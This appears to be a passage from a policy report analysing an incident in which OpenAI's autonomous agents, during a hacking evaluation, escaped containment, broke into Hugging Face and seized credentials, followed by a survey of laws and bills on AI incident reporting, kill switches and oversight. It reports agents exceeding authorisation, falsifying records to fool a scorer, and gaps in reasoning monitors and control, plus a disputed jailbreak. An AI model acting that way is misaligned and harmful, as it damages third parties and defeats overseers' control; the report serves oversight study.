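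Neither company could see the whole incident. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but not which model was involved or whose it was. OpenAI had records of what the agents were doing but had not connected them with any break-in. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again, asking it to cancel Hugging Face login credentials that OpenAI staff had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the attack, and that one of OpenAI's server addresses had appeared in its investigation.

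### Which monitors were running

On 27 June, OpenAI's security software detected agents scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI's technical report gives no reason for the advice, but they may have considered a hacking alert normal during a hacking test.

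A week later Artifactory crashed under the agents' traffic. Responders found an administrator account and add-on programs that nobody at OpenAI had authorised. They took Artifactory offline, closed the route the agents had used to become administrators, and rebuilt the service. Testing resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight the agents were back on the internet. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the crash did not know about the message board or understand its importance. One team had seen the board in late May, and so had the responders on 27 June, but the information had not reached the people who decided to restart testing.

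An alert on 19 July about an attack on OpenAI's own systems finally led the company to stop the tests. Staff began stopping them five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took full control of one of the machines running Artifactory. The secrets included credentials for the security monitoring tool.

OpenAI was not automatically checking the agents' reasoning on these tests. These models write out their reasoning before they act, in a "chain of thought", and a second model can read it for signs of cheating or hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company already ran such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It does not say whether the monitors covered the training runs in May and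 June when agents first learned to use Artifactory in this way. If they did, they evidently did not lead to an effective response.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, about nine days earlier than the actual alert on 19 July. The claim is plausible, because the agents often wrote frankly about what they were doing. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized". But OpenAI also says that it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current system includes those improvements, the incident is a poor test of it. OpenAI gives no figure for how many false alarms the system raises.

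Paging the team would have helped only if somebody had then stopped the test. To address this, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity when the most severe alerts arrive, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also developing software that would end a test if nobody responds, and eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

The new monitoring covers all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the more capable Astra class, it also covers all other tool use. On the cost, OpenAI says only that it is investing "significantly more" computing resources. As a rough comparison, the outside investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits to analyse around 1,300 transcripts and the message board, or about $300 per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the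 word fragments that a language model reads), and the investigators went over them repeatedly. A live monitor that read everything once should cost far less per transcript, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests alone, so the total might not be trivial.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, along with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was working under contract to METR. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the computing credits.

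Before the investigation began, the investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. These covered which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, whether they collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the nature of the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later.

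For their first two visits, Wijk and colleagues had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a fuller set, bringing the total to about 1,300, all with the agents' original reasoning. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

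OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, except for a general description of the terms. It limited them to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning and withheld some context about how the main model was trained and used. They say that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. This worry influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, they say, but they stand by their findings.

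The three investigators could not run the main model, because OpenAI had locked it away, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity. About 7% contained entries that agents had falsified, all apparently as small experiments, and the investigators could not rule out tampering too subtle for them to find. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. They never found out why a large share of the attacking agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

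A bigger limitation here is that the agreement did not cover how quickly OpenAI noticed. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, the events in training before 26 June and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators can therefore describe in detail what the agents did in the second week of July, but not what OpenAI's staff knew or when. The public has to rely on OpenAI and advisers it engaged, such as the security firm CrowdStrike, for information about the missed warnings and for the claim that OpenAI's new monitor would have caught the agents in time.

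More evidence emerged after the official reports. On 11 September three people at a start-up called Parse learned that OpenAI agents had tried to use their product in June, so they looked for other traces. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they and several colleagues recovered over 80,000 pieces of the agents' attack code through links that had been public for more than two months. Hugging Face recognised the code from its own investigation but did not know about the collection of links until the group told it on 21 September.

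### A security lapse, or a limit of company monitoring?

There is a good case that this was a preventable lapse in ordinary security. Many of the test environments shared a single Artifactory credential, and OpenAI had not applied its reasoning monitors to some of its riskiest tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others. The agents were also conspicuous, since they crashed the service they were using. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the company's summary, published the same day, says that they "should have".

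In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters is more pessimistic about monitoring itself. He argues that finding misconduct in one transcript is different from raising useful alerts across millions. The agents' speed and skill also support the pessimists. They got back onto the internet within about a day of the restart, using flaws unknown to OpenAI and the software's developer. If agents can take over much of a company's systems in under 13 hours, a warning left unread over a weekend is close to useless. The 30-minute rule would have been fast enough in July, but that margin will shrink if agents get faster.

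On balance, the details point to a lapse by OpenAI. Even without a better monitor, it would probably have prevented the break-in if it had stopped the tests in late June, or had kept them off in July until it understood how the agents were communicating. This should not reassure a regulator much, because a company eager to measure its next model has a reason to treat an ambiguous alert as harmless, and new software will not remove that reason.

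The incident is also weak evidence about agents that try to hide from people. Wijk and colleagues found that when these agents planned to falsify records, they meant to fool the automated scorer, and they showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. A monitor that reads reasoning would catch them more easily than agents that did disguise it.

It also mattered that the victim, Hugging Face, was a technology company with its own AI-assisted security. OpenAI would still have received its alert on 19 July if the agents had broken into an organisation that noticed nothing, but that alert concerned OpenAI's own systems. The link to Hugging Face became clear only because Hugging Face had already found the intruders and could recognise the stolen credentials.

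## What do governments learn about the most advanced AI systems?

OpenAI largely decided what outsiders could learn about the July break-in. A government with the right legal powers would not have to leave that decision to the company. The European Union has such powers on paper, California and New York have weaker ones, and the US federal government mostly depends on companies to volunteer information.

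### The rules so far

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, does not take effect until 1 January 2027. At the federal level, Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, imposes no duties on developers.

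| | Trigger | What the authorities receive | Deadline for incidents | Who may inspect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Notice of large models, technical documents on request, serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office, or experts it appoints | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
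| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use; developers also publish safety plans and model reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No inspectors | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Models above 10^26 FLOP from developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Incidents and ownership details; developers also publish safety plans | 72 hours | No inspectors | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
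| US executive order | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Early access to the model | None | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None |

The AI Office has by far the strongest of these powers. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP or the developer learns that it will. The AI Office can then demand documents on how the developer trained and tested the model. If those are not enough, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading documents risks the same fine as one that breaks the safety rules.

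The Act is vague about when companies must report incidents, but a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines. Companies that sign it promise to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen. Most of the leading Western developers have signed, although Meta refused.

SB 53 relies more on publication. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports that developers send it, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, but the law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts even if nobody is injured, provided the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.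 California might therefore have had no right to a report on a break-in like July's, in which nobody was physically hurt.

The compute thresholds will also become less effective as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the compute for an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP will fall below the threshold in the American state laws almost immediately, and below the EU's after about two years. The European Commission can still designate a model below the EU's threshold as posing a systemic risk.

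The federal scheme avoids this problem because it selects models by what they can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and a threshold for calling one a "covered frontier model". The law firm Ropes & Gray says that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify. Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get the model. Because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered.

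The order explicitly rules out a compulsory licence. Ropes & Gray expects that companies may come to treat the scheme as obligatory anyway, and the government gave them a good reason to cooperate when it blocked two companies' models that same month. However, the test covers only hacking, so it would miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a virus. The policy could also change quickly. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. A later president could also revoke the order without asking Congress.

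### Models that stay inside the company

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

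Governments would lose many of their chances to learn about a model if its developer kept it in-house. The federal access period comes before a release, so a company that plans no release has no reason to offer access. California requires a public report on a new model only when its developer makes it available to others. A company would therefore have to disclose less about a model it considered too dangerous to sell than about one it considered safe.

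The EU's position on models that are not on the market is less clear. The duty to notify the Commission can arise during training, but the Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, and it defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market. One of its recitals, which guide interpretation but do not create duties, would generally exclude purely internal uses, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company that used a model only in its own American offices could therefore reasonably argue that the Act did not apply, though the Commission could reasonably argue that it did.

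California's law gives the state some information about unreleased models, although its enforcement powers are weak. Developers must report incidents whether or not the model is public. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are the most direct legal source of information about unreleased models in the United States, but the companies write them and carry out the assessments themselves. Three months could also be too long to wait if progress speeds up as sharply as *Agreements Have a Clock* forecasts.

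Requiring a report on every internal model would have drawbacks. Developers train many experimental versions that they soon discard, and a government archive describing the best ones would attract foreign spies. These drawbacks are reasons to limit reports to the strongest models and those with access to important systems. They give much less reason to delay reports until a model is released, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

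### Three bills that would go further

Members of Congress have proposed several federal duties, but progress has been slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The most detailed proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July with four colleagues. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that one co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add language on containing AI systems because of the July incident.

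The bill's duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.
- A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year and send quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.
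- A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period, would have to retain a licensed verifier to assess whether its precautions were adequate.

Theft of weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that the earlier draft of the bill allowed 15 days for a report.

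The verifier is the most important addition. It would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, including those involved in internal use, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first, and would have to disclose any important limits on its access. METR and its colleagues had none of these rights at OpenAI. The developer would still choose its own verifier, and presumably pay it, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier that approved inadequate precautions, but almost nobody could sue the verifier.

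Verifiers would also have to apply a difficult standard. Under the bill, precautions are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Two competent verifiers could examine the same evidence and disagree completely, because there is no accepted way to estimate the probability that a new model will escape control, or to weigh that probability against the model's usefulness.

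A developer counts as large only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory with a huge budget and nothing to sell would not have to register or report on its internal use. Safe Superintelligence, which is worth $32 billion according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, might be such a company. Officials could also raise the compute threshold but not lower it, although they would more often need to lower it if algorithms keep improving.

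The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. That would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, depending on how a court interpreted "new". State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports, and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, is narrower but would give earlier warning. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in June. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, by capability or some other measure, and their developers would have seven days to report behaviour such as evading oversight, resisting shutdown or obtaining unauthorised access. They would also have to report certain dangerous abilities before anyone had misused them,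 and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. If the bill had been in force and OpenAI had treated the security alert of 27 June as reportable, its report would have been due a week before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI might have argued that the alert was not reportable, because the bill exempts some behaviour that a test is designed to elicit.

Another reportable ability is speeding up AI research without prompting, where this could have serious implications for security. Since AI already does a growing share of the work at the leading companies, they might have to report on nearly every new model. That could tell the government a great deal, or it could bury the important reports among routine ones.

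H.R. 9477 would restrict how officials could use a developer's report. They could act on it to reduce a danger to the public, but they could not otherwise use it to regulate the developer or bring a case against it. Companies would have less reason to keep quiet, which matters when no one else saw what happened. But officials who learned of a reckless practice from a report would have to find independent evidence before they could punish it. The Commerce Department could inspect records and issue subpoenas to check that developers were reporting properly, and could fine them up to $2 million a day.

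The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) is the most intrusive of the three. Senator Josh Hawley's bill would let the Energy Department demand a system's code, training data and weights, and would have the department run classified tests on it. Developers would have to cooperate from the time they took steps to start training. A developer that refused could not release the system and would be fined at least $1 million a day. The ban would cover only release, so the developer could keep using the system internally while the fines accumulated. A company with billions in revenue might be willing to pay the minimum fine of $365 million a year.

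### Could officials use fuller access?

Most of this information would go to small offices. In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technical specialists, and the Commission planned to spend about €9 million on contractors to help assess dangerous capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It tests models before release if developers agree, but has no legal power to demand them. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, is much smaller. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, Congress set aside up to $10 million for it. These figures are one or two years old, and the NSA does not publish what it spends on testing AI.

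A company that just qualifies for the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends an average of $3.3 billion a year on AI development, nearly forty times the British institute's budget. If the American centre spent nothing on salaries, its $10 million would pay for the computing in about 25 investigations like METR's.

These bodies therefore probably could not make full use of the access in S. 2938. Having a model's weights would let government testers remove its safeguards and run experiments that the developer could not observe or influence. The Energy Department is a sensible place to do this because it has supercomputers and long experience of guarding nuclear secrets. But the testers would also need the software that turns the weights into a working agent, and engineers who understood it. Each extra copy of the weights would also increase the risk that spies could steal them.

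For the same money, a right to read a company's logs and question its staff would probably be more useful than independent tests on a model's weights. METR and its colleagues explained the agents' behaviour without running OpenAI's main model. Independent tests would be valuable, however, if officials suspected a company of lying about which model it had submitted. Privately funded verifiers would save the government some money, but the Commerce Department would still need staff who could tell a careful assessment from a poor one.

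### Employees as a source

Employees may know things that a company leaves out of its reports, for example that a manager overruled a warning. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff responsible for addressing catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. In the EU, the AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and general whistleblower protections have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026.

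A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to decide who deserves such protection. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

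The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets, especially when those secrets would help others build dangerous models. But it could also use a broad confidentiality policy to punish unwelcome disclosures, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, colleagues who do not know the details may become more cautious about what they tell evaluators.

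SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is accurate, because METR is a private organisation and is not among the recipients of disclosures that the law covers. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed verifiers a right to speak to a company's staff and let members of the public report incidents confidentially. As introduced, though, it has no section forbidding developers to retaliate against employees who talk.

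## Can a government stop a dangerous AI system?

In June 2026 the US government got two AI models switched off for more than two weeks, though people still disagree about whether they were dangerous. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter with an order about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's newest and most powerful models. Anthropic cut off access for all customers worldwide within hours. Commerce ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* (2026).

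An official can therefore turn off a commercial model in an evening if its developer is an American company and complies. It is much less clear whether the law allowed this, and members of Congress have since proposed bills that would give officials explicit powers.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. It can use a private "is informed" letter to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. Those letters usually concerned particular customers, but the one to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national,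 anywhere, could use the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Americans in the United States could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*), so it could obey immediately only by cutting everybody off. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Chicago counted as foreign, while a French citizen with permanent residence in the United States did not.

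The letter did not explain the danger in any detail. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, publicly gave the government's side. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from helping with tasks such as hacking. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that they used export controls as a last resort after it refused.

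Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic said testers had searched for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It expected someone to find one eventually, so it also monitored use of the model and kept customer data for 30 days to help catch attacks.

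The public evidence does not settle who was right about this jailbreak, but Anthropic has a strong point about the standard for a recall. If no developer can rule out narrow jailbreaks, an official who treats any one of them as grounds for a recall could recall every leading model. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in statute, and that this order did not follow such a process.

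### Is using a chatbot an export?

Export law lets the Commerce Department control exports, but it is not obvious that someone who types a question into a chatbot receives an export. The regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that ordinary users receive no such release, since they never see the model's weights, architecture or source code.

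Commerce's past statements support that view. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that led companies to believe remote use of cloud software was not an export. The House of Representatives evidently took the same view, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access and would be largely unnecessary if existing controls already covered it.

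One of the government's two plausible replies relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities, it starts to look like a transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review responds that the regulations do not treat handing over the version of ordinary software that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

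Rozenshtein suggests that the models' answers could be the controlled technology, if they contain information necessary to build or use a regulated cyberweapon. This fits the government's stated worry much better. However, the letter required a licence for the models as a whole and did not identify any dangerous kind of answer. It also relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, which does not easily explain why a Canadian law firm was cut off.

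Other emergency powers would not have been legally safer. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block many dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency, but it exempts "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers might qualify. Harvard Law Review concludes that no single body of existing law squarely supports what Commerce did.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court on 23 June to strike down the order. Three days later Commerce let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, though not Fable 5, and by the end of the month it had withdrawn the order. The withdrawal probably left the court with little to decide, so the next company to receive such a letter may face the same uncertainty.

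The order also controlled who could use the models but left both with Anthropic, whose American staff could have kept running them. That made sense if the danger came from foreign hackers, but it would have been a poor response to a model acting on its own inside the company. Rozenshtein notes that a control covering foreign employees might even exclude researchers needed to fix the problem.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

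US Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July to replace this kind of improvisation. The bill would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

A company is covered only if it passes three tests. It must operate a covered AI system, offer that technology to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Read literally, the revenue test could exclude a new model that earned nothing last year, although officials would presumably count earlier versions. The computing test will also become outdated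 as costs fall. If the cost of reaching a given ability falls 4.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example, a rival could match a $100 million model a year later for about $22 million and fall outside the law. The Secretary would have to update both definitions every year, which should help.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which means any of the following:

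- The AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

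Only one of these requires that anyone be harmed. A model that hid a trivial mistake from its monitor could technically trigger the law, so the requirement that any order be proportionate to the incident would be very important. The Secretary could start by slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities.

Before giving an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that an incident had occurred. The company would then have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the weights and activity records, notify its users as far as it could, and confirm when it had finished. CISA would check compliance through an audit, remote data or a visit, and the Secretary would report to Congress.

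A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for when the Secretary must lift one, which is a serious omission for an emergency power.

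Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and breaking the other rules up to $2 million. $20 million is nearly 15 times the average daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year, but only about 15% of daily revenue for one that earns $50 billion, which might decide to pay. The Justice Department could also ask a court to intervene, which is probably the more important threat to a very large firm.

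### Would the Act have worked in July?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill addresses both the Hugging Face break-in and the problem that led to the June order, but the bill's text makes both claims doubtful.

As far as the public knows, the June jailbreak did not kill anyone or cause $100 million in damage. A tester demonstrated it, and the bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Commerce could have acted under the bill only by arguing that a jailbroken model was pursuing unintended goals in real use.

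That exclusion is a bigger problem in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test. Officials could reply that the test ended when the agents entered another company's servers. The bill would support the officials by requiring a "controlled environment" for red-teaming, but it does not define "other structured testing". Congress could fix this by excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

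The exclusion makes some sense, because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and a law that punished them for finding it would discourage them from looking. But no developer has a good reason to want an exemption for attacks on strangers.

Even without the exclusion, the order would probably have come too late. The 15-day deadline starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so the date of the report depends on what OpenAI should have recognised:

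| When OpenAI became aware | Report due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, when agents first reached the internet without permission | 10 June | The break-in was still a month away |
| 27 June, when a security alert led staff to the agents' messages | 12 July | The agents had been inside Hugging Face for a day |
| 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in | 4 August | OpenAI had told the public two weeks earlier |

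Only the earliest date would have given the government a useful warning. The agents' behaviour in May apparently arose in training, which may not count as "testing", so OpenAI might have had to report it. By 20 July the company had already begun stopping the tests, so a shutdown order would have had little effect.

The duty to have an off switch would also have changed little, since OpenAI was already able to stop its tests and chose not to on 27 June. The duty might matter more in a worse case. On 19 July the agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so a switch that depended on systems within their reach might not have worked. The bill leaves such engineering questions to CISA, which would publish voluntary standards.

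Some critics think that a compulsory switch would create new dangers. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this charge in its title, and a commentary in CyberScoop warns that fixing the problem "won't be that simple". An attacker who seized the controls could cause trouble by turning off a model that hospitals or power companies relied on. But under the bill, the company would carry out the order, presumably using some existing way of turning off its servers, and the government would have no switch of its own. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and could have companies prepare to move essential services to a backup.

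### A company with no outside customers

The Kill Switch Act would not cover a company that did not offer its models to anyone outside the company, however powerful the models were. Such a company would fail the second test, and probably the revenue test. The Act would not require it to maintain an off switch or report an incident, and would not let the Secretary give it orders.

A company with public products and a stronger internal model is a harder case. OpenAI, for example, would be covered because of ChatGPT. The Act defines a covered system only by the cost of its computing, so officials could argue that it reached all of OpenAI's expensive models, including those the company never sold. OpenAI could argue that the words "such technology" limit the Act to systems it offers to outsiders. The dispute would matter in a case like July's, when most of the agents ran on an unreleased research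 model.

The Secretary could perhaps close the gap when updating the definitions, but a company could reasonably argue that officials cannot abolish a requirement Congress wrote. It would be safer for Congress to define coverage by spending on computing and drop the test about outside customers. This change matters more if Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest future models for internal use, as some of their staff were discussing in November.

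### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar would intervene much earlier and would apply inside companies as well as to their products. When the bill was announced on 3 September, its summary defined superintelligence to include systems that only matched human performance. The version introduced on 23 September covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

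Superintelligence would be permanently illegal. Less capable "advanced" systems, those trained with at least 10^25 operations, would face an immediate pause until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. The EU uses the same threshold only to add extra duties. The leading models had reached this threshold by early 2025, so the pause would affect every frontier developer. A later Congress that disliked AI could prolong the pause indefinitely by refusing to fund the department's staff.

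After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The official summary by Sanders and Casar says the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities, supervise the removal of any it found, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This would require extensive access to companies' internal systems, but the summary does not explain how officials would get it.

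Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Reason, the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

Sanders mainly argues that it would be irresponsible to let the industry's leaders continue, because they themselves say they may lose control of what they are building. His office also says that Meta and OpenAI both promised in 2025 to halt development if they could not make a system safe, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Casar argues that no other industry gets to set safety rules according to its own tolerance for risk.

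Some people who build these systems agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including a DeepMind engineer who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. According to the article, the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific advances, as well as lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI and that he hopes for medical breakthroughs too. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a more sympathetic critic, supports an AI agency and could accept a pause lasting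 years, but opposes a permanent ban by one country.

### Does the ban cover existing AI?

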